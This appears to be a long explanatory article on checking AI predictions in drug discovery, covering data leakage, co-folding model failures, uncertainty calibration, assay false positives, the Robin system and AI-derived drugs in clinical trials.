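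Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Leak Proof PDBBind*, produced another cleaned version, with an independent test set of complexes published since 2020. Cleaning can still leave very similar molecules in both the training and test sets. *Addendum*, a supplement to the paper on the data-splitting program DataSAIL, points out that this version allows a ligand similarity of up to 0.99 between the two sets, out of a maximum of 1.

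A random split usually leaves many similar molecules in both the training and test sets. Li and colleagues' survey of molecular property prediction describes stricter methods. A scaffold split puts all molecules with the same core of rings and linkers in the same set, a cluster split does the same for molecules with similar fragments, and a time split trains on older molecules and tests on newer ones. The time split is closest to real use, because chemists want predictions for molecules that nobody has made yet. *Budget-Constrained Compound Library Prioritization with Risk Awareness and Uncertainty Quantification* (Liang, 2026) reports a rank correlation between predicted and measured activity of 0.77 on held-out older molecules and 0.52 on molecules recorded after 2020.

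A language model may have seen the test answers during training. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for the published solubility of molecules in ESOL, a widely used dataset. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37% of the values to three significant figures. Its error was also almost the same with 30 example molecules in the prompt as with 976, whereas conventional models improved a lot with more examples. A team can check whether its own model's error also barely changes as examples are added.

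### Similar molecules and activity cliffs

The next check is whether the candidate closely resembles any molecule in the training data, because a model's predictions deserve less trust when it doesn't. Chemists often measure the similarity of two molecules by listing the small fragments in each and dividing the number they share by the number that occur in either. If one molecule has 40 fragments, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

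Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four co-folding models on 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after the models' training data ended. The more a ligand's pose and pocket resembled those in a training structure, the more often the models were right. The researchers conclude that the models largely memorise poses. Boltz-2, which had almost two more years of training data, was no better on unfamiliar structures, although the extra data made fewer structures unfamiliar.

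Kim and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested AlphaFold 3 on 489 ligands whose structures they had not yet published. The ligands bind to Mac1, a protein in the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate for ligands unlike any in its training data as for the others. The two findings may be compatible, because chemically different Mac1 ligands make many of the same contacts with the protein. Since a new molecule can bind in a familiar pose, chemists should compare the predicted pose with known structures as well as the molecule with known molecules.

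A model can mispredict a molecule's activity even when its training data contains a very similar molecule. A pair of very similar molecules with very different activity is called an activity cliff. For example, adding one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) may stop a ligand from fitting into its pocket. Chemists express binding strength on a logarithmic scale, pK, where one unit is a factor of ten. If the original molecule has a pK of 8, a model might predict 7.9 for the methylated one. If its true pK is 5, the prediction is wrong by a factor of about 800, and checking the molecule's similarity to the training data would not reveal the error.

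Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four co-folding models with small changes of this kind to glucose bound to an enzyme. They added methyl groups to the glucose one at a time, removing hydrogen bonds that hold it in place. After the first addition, three of the models barely changed the predicted pose, and only Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket.

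Chemists can look for cliffs by comparing the measured activities of the molecules most similar to the candidate. If these activities vary widely, the prediction is unreliable even if the candidate looks familiar. Graber and colleagues kept similar complexes with different binding strengths in their cleaned data because a model can learn about cliffs from such pairs.

### Comparing with a simple model

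A complicated model should beat a simple one on the same test molecules. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that on novel protein families, a random forest (an older method that averages many decision trees) predicted binding strength better than two co-folding models. Looking up the most similar ligands worked about as well as the co-folding models. *TEMPL* offers a similar baseline for poses, using known structures as templates.

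The best simple model varies with the task. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) compared LightGBM, which uses decision trees, with ten neural methods on 22 datasets of ADMET properties. By each dataset's own accuracy measure, LightGBM came first more often than any other method but came last on some datasets. The researchers recommend both LightGBM and a group of neural networks as baselines.

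They also found that a small test can easily rank the wrong method first. When they trained each method once and tested it on one-fifth of the molecules, the most accurate method overall came first only 37% of the time. A supplier's claim that its model narrowly beat a rival on a single split of the data is therefore weak evidence that the model is better. They also cite an audit that found leakage and choices influenced by the test data among leading entries on the public ranking for these datasets.

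### Impossible poses

Researchers usually count a pose as correct if its atoms are within about 2 ångströms (Å) of their real positions, measured by a kind of average called the root-mean-square deviation. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a molecule are about 1.5 Å apart. Nobody knows the real positions for a new molecule, but software can still reject physically impossible poses.

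PoseBusters is a program that checks a predicted pose, the way a drug molecule is expected to fit into a protein, for faults such as stretched bonds, overlapping atoms and incorrect chemistry. *PoseBusters*, the paper that introduced it, tested five deep-learning docking methods and two standard programs. None of the deep-learning methods beat the standard programs when a pose had to be physically possible as well as close to the experimental one.

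Co-folding models make similar mistakes. In Škrinjar and colleagues' tests, 23% of predictions put an atom of the ligand too close to an atom of the protein (for two carbon atoms, closer than about 2.6 Å). In 16% of predictions, part of the ligand was a mirror image of what it should have been, which makes it a different substance. Boltz-1x, a later version of one model, avoids most of these faults because its developers added physical constraints to the process that generates the pose, but its poses were not correct any more often.

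Passing PoseBusters is therefore a minimum requirement. *Integrating Machine Learning-Based Pose Sampling with Established Scoring Functions for Virtual Screening* describes a test of DiffDock-L, a deep-learning docking method, on 2,785 known active compounds. DiffDock-L produced at least one physically valid pose for 2,772 of them, but a valid pose closely matched the contacts in an experimental structure of the same protein for only 610. Some of the others may bind in a way that no experiment has recorded, but a physically valid pose is still much easier to produce than a correct one. The PoseBusters check takes little computation, and *EasyDock 1.3*, a docking program, can run it automatically and filter out molecules that fail.

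### How far to trust a confident structure

AlphaFold gives each residue (one amino acid in the protein chain) a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This is the model's own estimate of how well the distances between nearby atoms in its predicted structure would match those in an experimental one. Because the score covers only nearby atoms, two parts of a protein can both have a high pLDDT and still be in the wrong positions relative to each other. The ipTM score, from 0 to 1, estimates how accurately the model has placed two parts of a complex, such as a protein and its ligand, relative to each other. Neither score measures how strongly the ligand binds.

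Users generally treat a pLDDT above 70 as high confidence and one above 90 as very high. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold with structures from X-ray crystallography. The table gives the error in the position of each residue's central carbon atom.

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
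|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Experiments vary too, but less. When researchers crystallised the same protein in two different ways, the median difference was 0.3 Å.

For drug design, the side chains matter most because they project into the pocket and touch the ligand. Among residues with a pLDDT above 70, 20% of the side chains had a different shape from the experimental one, and 7% clearly contradicted the X-ray data. The corresponding figures for two crystals of the same protein were 6% and 2%. If a pocket has 15 side chains, each with an independent 7% chance of being clearly wrong, about two pockets in three will contain at least one error. Real errors may cluster, in which case fewer pockets would contain one.

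A flawed structure can still be useful. Kim and colleagues cite later searches in which docking to AlphaFold 2 structures found ligands similar in number and quality to those found by docking to experimental structures.

When AlphaFold 3's developers introduced it in 2024, they reported that it sometimes invents a compact, plausible structure for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. It usually gives these parts a very low confidence score (pLDDT), so a user who checks the score gets a warning.

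Masters and colleagues found that structure-prediction models can also invent a fit between a protein and a small molecule, and that this error comes with less warning. In CDK2, a protein that binds the small molecule ATP, they replaced every amino acid touching the ATP with glycine, the smallest one, which has almost no side chain. AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding models still placed the ATP in the pocket the same way. The researchers then used phenylalanine, whose bulky ring should fill the pocket and push the ATP out. Two of the models left the ATP entirely inside, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but the results were similar for a second protein whose structure was not.

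The researchers repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. More than half of the poses it had originally predicted correctly stayed the same after the researchers destroyed the pocket. Even among complexes with a confidence score above 80, the ligand stayed in its original position in 42% to 52% of cases, depending on the change, compared with 78% when they changed nothing.

Nobody made these altered proteins, so the study can't show that every ligand would have stopped binding. A co-folding model also has to place every molecule it receives, so it has no way to indicate that a ligand doesn't bind, just as a tuberculosis classifier will score even a knee X-ray. But if a pose stays the same after its main contacts are removed, it can't depend much on those contacts. Chemists can run this test on their own candidate, much as researchers swapped the markers on X-rays to look for shortcuts.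 If the pose and the confidence don't change, the prediction is weak evidence that the molecule fits this particular pocket.

Predictions for whole proteins show the same insensitivity. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, made disruptive changes to the sequences of 200 proteins. With 20% of the residues replaced, AlphaFold 3's average confidence was 0.62, still above the 0.6 that users commonly treat as high. With 40% replaced, the predicted structures of single-chain proteins on average kept the same overall shape. The researchers did not determine the real shapes of these altered proteins. But they also tested 15 proteins known from experiments to change shape after certain mutations, and AlphaFold 3 mostly still predicted the original shape.

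The scores are somewhat informative for ordinary ligands. In Kim and colleagues' Mac1 test, the AUC for separating correct poses from incorrect ones was about 0.75 for AlphaFold 3's ligand pLDDT and for the ipTM of Chai-1 and Boltz-2. Boltz-2's predicted binding strength was barely better than chance (0.54), so strong predicted binding is little evidence that the pose is right. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) examines another sign, agreement among 25 poses that a model generates for the same ligand. This is like asking a language model the same question repeatedly, and it probably has the same weakness, since a model that has memorised a pose could reproduce it every time.

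### Uncertainty estimates for molecular properties

Models that predict properties such as toxicity can also produce an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. Fredsgaard and colleagues compared these estimates across eleven methods, after calibrating each method on separate molecules. A group of ten networks using Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its prediction changes, did best on average. Its lead over the other groups of networks was too small to be statistically clear, and no method was best on every dataset.

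Without calibration, Monte Carlo dropout can fail badly. Badkul and Xie (2025), in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, tested ranges meant to contain the true binding strength 90% of the time, using molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds. The dropout ranges contained it only 16% of the time. Standard conformal prediction, which sets the ranges from errors on calibration molecules, reached 91%. But its ranges were almost eleven times as wide as the dropout ranges and had nearly the same width for every molecule, so they didn't show which predictions were least reliable.

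Language models' stated uncertainty is about as informative as that of conventional models. Busch and colleagues gave seven language models 30 to 1,000 example molecules and asked each for a prediction and its likely error. On the three datasets the models hadn't memorised, the rank correlation between stated and actual error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never above 0.46, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The researchers did not test whether the stated errors were the right size. The predictions were good when data were scarce. With 30 examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5's error in predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water was about half that of TabPFN, a strong conventional model (0.60 against 1.17).

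As in disease screening, an uncertainty estimate can be right on average but wrong for the rarer class. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* reports how often conformal prediction sets, designed to include the correct label 90% of the time, did so for that class.

| Dataset | Share in the rarer class | Coverage of that class, one cut-off | Coverage, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
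| Entry into the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% |
| A laboratory toxicity test | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% |

In the last dataset, nearly all the toxic compounds got a set of labels that left out "toxic". Separate cut-offs fixed this, but the average set then contained 1.75 of the two possible labels. Most compounds therefore got both "toxic" and "not toxic", and only a laboratory test could show which was correct. Each test included only about 28 toxic compounds, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

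### What blind challenges show

In a blind challenge, entrants submit predictions before the organisers release the experimental results, so nobody can tune a model to the answers. CASP, a long-running competition for protein structure prediction, added a pilot test of protein–ligand complexes in its fifteenth round. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude from it that many published experimental structures are too imprecise to judge a pose, and that many new complexes closely resemble old ones. In the next round, drug companies supplied a few unpublished complexes, but very similar structures were already public, and most of the relevant deep-learning methods weren't entered. The results therefore don't establish how well co-folding works on new drug targets.

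Fredsgaard and colleagues point to a prediction challenge for molecular properties, run by ASAP, Polaris and OpenADMET, which used unpublished measurements from an active drug programme and tested models on later compounds. This is closer to what a project team needs than a random split of old data. Busch and colleagues later used the challenge's data on a coronavirus protein as one of their datasets. With 30 examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate than all eight conventional methods, but its advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

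Kim and colleagues' Mac1 test had an advantage similar to that of a competition, since the structures were unpublished when the developers trained the models. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their real positions, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a standard docking program placed 40%. The co-folding models did worse when the protein changed shape. AlphaFold 3 predicted only 4 of 19 cases in which the protein's backbone had twisted and none of 20 in which a loop had opened.

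This is good evidence that co-folding can position new ligands in a well-studied pocket. Every ligand in the test was known to bind, so the result doesn't show whether the models can recognise a molecule that doesn't bind. The three docking searches did test this, and in them AlphaFold 3's confidence was less useful than the docking scores.

### The chemist's judgement

By this stage, the list of candidates should be short enough to check with slower methods. According to *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a perspective on drug design, co-folding models are not yet accurate enough to rank molecules with similar binding strengths. Free energy perturbation, a detailed simulation of the physics of binding, is more accurate but typically takes hours to days per molecule. That is too slow for a large library, but a team could use it on a dozen candidates.

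A medicinal chemist then judges whether the molecule is worth making. An activity model may give a high score to a compound that breaks down in water, reacts with many proteins besides its target or needs twenty steps to make. Software can flag some of these problems. Liang's program combines the predicted activity with warnings about toxicity, stability, difficult synthesis and reactive groups, and ranks risky molecules lower. Liang treats the warnings as reasons for a closer look. In a test on 100 molecules whose activity was withheld from the program, nine of its top ten were active. The test didn't assess the judgement of the chemists who would read the ranking.

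A chemist may also be able to replace an unstable group or find a version that is easier to make. The result is a new molecule, and a small change in structure can cause a large change in activity, called an activity cliff, so the team should repeat the earlier checks before making it.

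## Confirming a candidate in the laboratory and in trials

Once a team has made or bought a molecule, it can test the prediction in experiments. Laboratory tests, or assays, also produce false positives, and some of these recur every time someone repeats the test, so chemists use a series of tests that fail in different ways.

### What each test rules out

| Test | False result it removes | What can still be wrong |
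|---|---|---|
| Identity and purity | The sample is another substance, or an impurity causes the effect | The right substance may do nothing |
| Repeats at several concentrations | A one-off error, such as a badly filled well | A fault that recurs every time |
| Counter-screens | Clumping molecules, or interference with the signal | Interference that nobody tested for |
| Orthogonal assay | An artefact of the first assay's method | The effect may come from another protein |
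| Direct measurement of binding | An effect that doesn't involve the target | Binding may not change what the protein does |
| Cells | A molecule that can't enter cells, or that kills them | A dish of cells lacks the rest of the body |
| Animals | A molecule that the body destroys or that is toxic | The human disease may behave differently |
| Trials in people | A drug that doesn't help patients | Rare or late side effects |

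Chemists check a sample's purity first because a trace of another compound can produce a misleadingly good result. Suppose they test a sample at 10 micromolar, and 1% of it is an impurity that blocks half of the protein's activity at 0.1 micromolar. The impurity alone would make the sample look like a moderately good drug candidate.

Next, the team repeats the test at several concentrations and fits a curve:

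effect = maximum effect × c^h / (c^h + K^h)

Here c is the concentration, K is the concentration that gives half the maximum effect, and h is the steepness. If one molecule binds to one site on the protein, h is usually close to 1, and raising the effect from 10% to 90% of the maximum takes an 81-fold increase in concentration. If h is 3, it takes about a 4.3-fold increase. Such a steep curve can be a sign of aggregation, in which molecules clump into particles that trap proteins indiscriminately.

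A counter-screen tests for a specific artefact, such as aggregation. Adding a little detergent breaks up most clumps, so an inhibitor that stops working in detergent was probably aggregating. Many assays measure light, and a coloured or fluorescent molecule can change the reading without affecting the protein. Running the assay without the protein reveals this interference.

An orthogonal assay measures the same effect by a different physical principle. If the first assay used fluorescence to follow an enzyme's reaction, the second could use mass spectrometry to weigh the products. To test binding directly, chemists can fix the protein to a sensor that responds when a molecule attaches, or use X-ray crystallography to see where the molecule sits. The crystal structure also shows whether the predicted pose was right, which a model's confidence score can't do reliably.

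### Two assays with the same fault

Suppose a team buys 100 molecules, of which 10 bind to the target. The first assay has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. On average, it finds 9 of the 10 binders and wrongly flags 4.5 of the other 90. The team then tests the positives in a second assay with the same error rates.

| | True positives | False positives | Share that truly bind |
|---|---|---|---|
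| After the first assay | 9 | 4.5 | 67% |
| After an independent second assay | 8.1 | 0.2 | 97% |
| After a second assay with the same interference | 8.1 | 4.5 | 64% |

An independent second assay removes 95% of the false positives. The last row shows the case where all 4.5 false positives are fluorescent molecules and both assays measure fluorescence. The second assay removes none of them and misses a tenth of the 9 real binders, or 0.9 on average, so the list is slightly worse than before.

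When fewer molecules bind, it takes more assays to remove the false positives. If only 100 of 10,000 molecules bind, the first assay gives 90 true positives and 495 false ones. A second independent assay leaves 81 true positives and about 25 false ones, so nearly a quarter of the remaining molecules don't bind. A third leaves 73 true positives and about one false positive.

### Counting hits in a prospective screen

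In a prospective screen, researchers choose molecules with a model and only then test them. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* ranks this kind of experiment above benchmark tests on existing data. Researchers should report how many molecules they tested, since a hit rate from a small number is imprecise. Rahman and colleagues found 5 hits among 43 natural products, which is compatible with a true hit rate of about 4% to 25%. García-Ortegón and colleagues found that 54% of 156 molecules were active, which gives a narrower range of about 46% to 62%.

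These two rates don't show which model is better, because the teams used different bacteria, libraries and rules for choosing molecules, and each rate depends on how much inhibition counts as activity. A fairer test would add molecules chosen at random, or by an older method, to the same assay without telling the staff which are which. Teams should also report how far each hit has progressed through the sequence. A compound that stops bacteria growing has passed a demanding test, but it may work by poisoning every kind of cell.

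### Robin and macular degeneration

In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organisation, describe a system of language models that proposes treatments, suggests experiments and analyses the results. They tried the system, also called Robin, on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. After searching the literature, Robin suggested helping the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye, to engulf and clear more waste. It then listed 30 existing drugs that might do this, and a language model ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

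Human researchers did all the laboratory work. They tested the top five candidates and found that a compound called Y-27632 increased the cells' uptake. This finding was only partly new, because Robin's literature search had included a paper showing the same effect in cells from human donors. Robin then proposed a second list, and the researchers tested ten drugs from it. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

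Robin's analysis of the data found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Such an analysis involves deciding which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that human scientists also make different choices. They add that Robin's data analysis relies heavily on prompts from experts.

The assay could also mislead. Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensitive cells, which they clear in the eye. The researchers instead used beads that glow in acid, because these were available. The beads light up inside the acidic compartments where cells digest what they have engulfed, so a drug that made those compartments more acidic might brighten the beads without increasing uptake. One way to check would be to count the engulfed beads under a microscope.

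Later tests, reported in an update to Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, added some support using human retinal cells from donors' tissue instead of a long-established laboratory line. The update also describes a second candidate, KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm and has not been used in people. The abstract of the paper in *Nature*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), says the team confirmed the effects of both drugs "in vitro", meaning outside a living body. As Hindustan Times points out, the work did not show that either drug would preserve sight. Testing that would require a trial that follows patients' vision, probably for years, because the disease progresses slowly.

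### AI-derived drugs in trials

REC-994 shows how a promising early result can disappear. Recursion trains models on images of human cells undergoing chemical and genetic changes. An early version of its system picked out the drug for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which abnormal clusters of blood vessels in the brain can cause seizures and strokes. According to Fierce Biotech's *Recursion's phase 2 brain disease trial yields scant evidence of efficacy*, 62 patients took REC-994 or a placebo for a year. The trial met its main goal, safety. Scans suggested that the higher dose shrank the lesions, but patients reported no improvement.

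Recursion (2025) later reported at a stroke conference that the lesions had shrunk in 10 of 20 patients on the higher dose and in 5 of 18 on placebo. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in seven. The company had also looked at two doses and several outcomes, which made at least one encouraging result more likely. It said the trial was too small to show a statistical difference from placebo.

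The trial continued, and patients who had been on placebo switched to the higher dose, which tested the same idea again in newly treated patients. Recursion (2025) reported in May that this group showed no promising trends, and that patients who had taken the higher dose all along now looked no different from untreated ones. Switching from the lower dose to the higher one didn't help either, according to a company statement in Alliance to Cure's *Recursion’s REC-994* (2025). Recursion stopped developing the drug.

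Rentosertib is further along but still unproven. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually destroys the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the drug reduced scarring in several organs in animals and that 78 healthy volunteers took part in a first safety trial.

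A later trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dose schedules or placebo, with about 18 in each group. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* says the trial was meant to test safety and tolerability over 12 weeks, and lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare side effects. The trial also produced a promising result on lung capacity. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that by the end of the trial, patients on the highest single daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20.3 ml. With groups this small, a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference.

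The trial that can settle the question has only just started. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose. The company plans to compare rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks, measuring how fast they lose lung capacity. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is the clearest success so far. In trials against placebo and an existing drug, about 70% of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to its owner, Takeda. Another trial compared it with deucravacitinib, a similar pill, in 606 people. Takeda Canada's *Takeda's Zasocitinib Achieved Significantly Greater Complete Skin Clearance Than Deucravacitinib* (2026) reports that the skin cleared completely in more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib,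 over 2.5 times the rate on deucravacitinib. Both sets of results come from the company's own summaries. The FDA has accepted the application and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

It is less clear how much AI contributed to the success. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* says that the drug's makers designed it with AI. But zasocitinib blocks TYK2, the same protein as deucravacitinib, so researchers already knew that blocking it helps patients. The trials therefore tested the molecule's design, not the choice of target. A good result for rentosertib would support both, because no approved drug for the disease works through TNIK.

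Recursion has since had better results with REC-4881, a drug for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that causes many polyps to grow in the gut. In the first six patients, a combined measure of polyp number and size fell by a median of 43%, although one patient got much worse. In a larger group, Recursion's *New Phase 2 REC-4881 Data Presented at CGA-IGC* (2026) gives a median fall of 47%, and most patients were still below their starting level 12 weeks after stopping treatment. Unlike the signal for REC-994, this one persisted when more patients were added. However, each patient was compared with their own earlier measurement, and people who join a trial when their disease is at its worst may improve somewhat anyway. Recursion (2026) plans to start a trial in about 200 adults in the second half of 2027, which will count events such as the removal of large polyps.

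Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way* cites a 2024 study in which 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in early trials, compared with 40% to 65% historically. Early trials mostly test safety, so a harmless drug that doesn't work can pass them. REC-994 also met its safety goal. The figure is reasonable evidence that AI helps chemists avoid toxic molecules, but it provides little information about whether the drugs treat disease.

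### Targets and biomarkers

Models also propose targets, which are genes or proteins that a drug might act on, and biomarkers, which are measurements that predict a disease or its course. In these cases researchers have no drug molecule to put through the sequence of assays, so they need other ways to find the false positives.

A biomarker only has to predict, and the main test is whether it does so in a new group of patients. Suppose researchers measure 20,000 genes in patients and healthy people, and 50 of those genes are truly linked to the disease. A statistical test that catches 80% of real links and has a 5% false positive rate gives 40 real markers and about 1,000 false ones. If the researchers repeat the test in a second, independent group and require the difference to go in the same direction, 32 of the real markers and about 25 of the false ones pass again. A stricter cut-off or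 a third group would remove most of the remaining false markers.

As with assays, a second group helps only if it doesn't share the first one's faults. If both hospitals processed patients' samples on one day and healthy people's samples on another, a difference between the days could be mistaken for a sign of disease in both. Dajiang Liu told Schley in an interview that a technically strong analysis can still be scientifically flawed if the causal interpretation is wrong.

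A drug works only if changing its target changes the disease, so even a target that predicts the disease perfectly may be useless. If a protein rises because the lungs are scarring but doesn't cause the scars, blocking it won't treat the scarring. The example of the asthma patients involved a similar confounding problem. Researchers therefore have to alter the target, for example by switching off its gene, and see whether the disease changes.

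Robin's second proposal still needs this test. The researchers measured gene activity in cells treated with the drug Y-27632, and Robin's analysis found that the gene *ABCA1*, which helps cells pump out fats, had become three times as active. The p-value of about 10⁻⁸³ is very strong evidence that the gene's activity rose, but it doesn't show whether the rise helps the cells. If treated cells without a working *ABCA1* gene cleared waste just as well, the gene would not explain the drug's effect on clearance.

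Recursion (2026) describes a fuller process, carried out with the drug company Genentech. The partners switched off genes one by one across the genome in human nerve cells grown from stem cells, and used the results to predict new targets. Candidates then had to pass tests of the biological pathway, their function and finally whether altering them changed signs of neurological disease. Genentech has taken one target into early drug discovery. This is the right kind of evidence, but the account is the company's own, and changing nerve cells in a dish is still far from treating a patient. Earlier targets for pulmonary fibrosis also looked good in the laboratory and then failed in people.

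### An idea to test, or evidence?

Omics is the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules. *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026) separates two uses of AI that carry very different risks. In the first, a model suggests something for researchers to test, such as a drug candidate. If the suggestion is wrong, they lose time and money, as they would by following a colleague's bad idea. In the second, the model produces data that researchers analyse in place of measurements. An invented feature can then become part of the evidence for a discovery, and no later step is certain to remove it.

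The second kind of error can be hard to see. In an interview with Öz (2026), *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, Burger says the usual problem is real data that AI has distorted somewhere in a long computation. For example, some methods for mapping gene activity across a tissue use a model to fill in missing values. *From descriptive to generative* warns that these values need independent validation before anyone treats them as biological findings.

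Robin's drug suggestions were ideas that experiments then tested, but its analysis of those experiments was itself evidence, and anyone who relied on it alone would have believed in a 7.5-fold effect. Robin didn't invent any measurements, but the gap between the two analyses shows why a person should repeat the analysis as well as the experiment.

Burger suggests that it is safer to generate only the control group. If the generated controls vary too much, real effects become harder to detect, but false discoveries don't become more common. Controls that vary too little do make false discoveries more common. Suppose levels of a protein have a standard deviation of 10 units in healthy people, and a laboratory calls a level raised if it is higher than in 95% of controls. If the generated controls had a standard deviation of 14, only about 1% of healthy people would be classed as having raised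 levels, instead of 5%. With a standard deviation of 7, about 12% would. Burger's argument also assumes that the generated data have no obvious bias, so a laboratory has to compare them with real controls first.

Some companies want to use synthetic patients in clinical trials. These are predictions of how each participant would have fared without the drug. Unlearn.AI, which makes synthetic patients, estimated from modelling that using them could have cut the control group by 38% in a Parkinson's trial and 23% in an Alzheimer's study.

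A useless drug can appear to work if it is tested against synthetic patients whose outcomes are predicted from old trials. If patients in those trials lost 200 ml of lung capacity a year, but better care has since reduced the loss to 150 ml, the drug will appear to save 50 ml a year. A real control group would also lose 150 ml, showing that the drug does nothing. A safer design keeps some real controls and uses the predictions only to adjust for differences between patients in both groups. The error of 50 ml then affects both groups equally and cancels out. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real outcomes, this adjustment removes a quarter of the random variation, so the trial needs about a quarter fewer patients.

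### What drug regulators ask for

Regulators judge a drug by its experiments and trials, however its makers found it, but they do ask about the AI when its output is part of the evidence.

In January 2025, the US FDA issued draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance does not cover drug discovery. Under it, a company first states the question the model will help answer and the model's context of use, meaning exactly what the model does and what other evidence there is. The company then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Next, it plans how to show that the model is credible for this use, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough.

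In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which trial participants are at low risk. Those participants go home after their dose instead of staying under observation. The risk is high both because the decision depends on the model alone and because a confident error could kill someone. The company would need much stronger evidence than for a model that only adds to other safety checks. If the evidence isn't strong enough, the company can collect more, reduce the model's role or stop using it.

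A 2024 reflection paper from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also sorts uses by risk. It treats drug discovery as low-risk, since a poor model mostly harms the company, but calls for higher standards if the results are used as evidence for approval. For a drug's main trials, the company has to fix and document the model before anyone opens the data for analysis, and the model may not keep learning during the trial. Otherwise the company could adjust it, even unintentionally, until the drug looked effective. In January 2026, the two agencies jointly published ten general principles, including a clear context of use and checks in proportion to the risk. None of these documents is legally binding.

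### Candidates that nobody tests

These checks apply only to candidates that a model selected, so they can't show how many good ones it rejected. Burger considers this the main drawback of using AI to choose what to test, though he notes that older ways of choosing had it too.

Suppose a library of 100,000 molecules contains 100 active ones. A model selects 1,000 molecules, and the laboratory confirms that 40 of them are active. The hit rate of 4% is forty times the library average, so the screen looks very successful. But the other 60 active molecules are among the 99,000 that the model rejected. If the team tests a random 1,000 of these, it will find 0.6 active ones on average, and more than half the time it will find none. If it finds none, there could still be almost 300 active molecules among the rejects, by the 3/n rule for missed cases.

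Comparing two selection methods gives a cheaper estimate of how many active molecules there are. If one method finds 40, a second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the second method has found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it finds the same share of all active molecules, there are about 100 in total (30 ÷ 0.3). This works only if the methods are independent, and two models trained on the same data tend to favour the same molecules. If the lists had 24 in common, the estimate would fall to 50, and the team would wrongly conclude that the 46 molecules it had found were nearly all of them.

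A team can also remove known active molecules from the training data, hide them in the library, and count how many the model selects. The result is probably too favourable if these molecules resemble others that remain in the training data. With Robin, the researchers tested only the top five of the first 30 candidates, so the experiment can't show whether higher-ranked candidates were better than lower-ranked ones. Testing five from the bottom of the list as well would have allowed a rough comparison.

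Small trials can also miss drugs that work. If a drug truly raises from 28% to 50% the share of patients whose lesions shrink, a trial with 20 patients per group would find a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten. Finding it eight times in ten would take about 75 patients per group. Companies also drop drugs for other reasons. When Recursion stopped work on REC-994, it also considered licensing out a drug for a gut infection, because newer treatments had left few patients who needed it.
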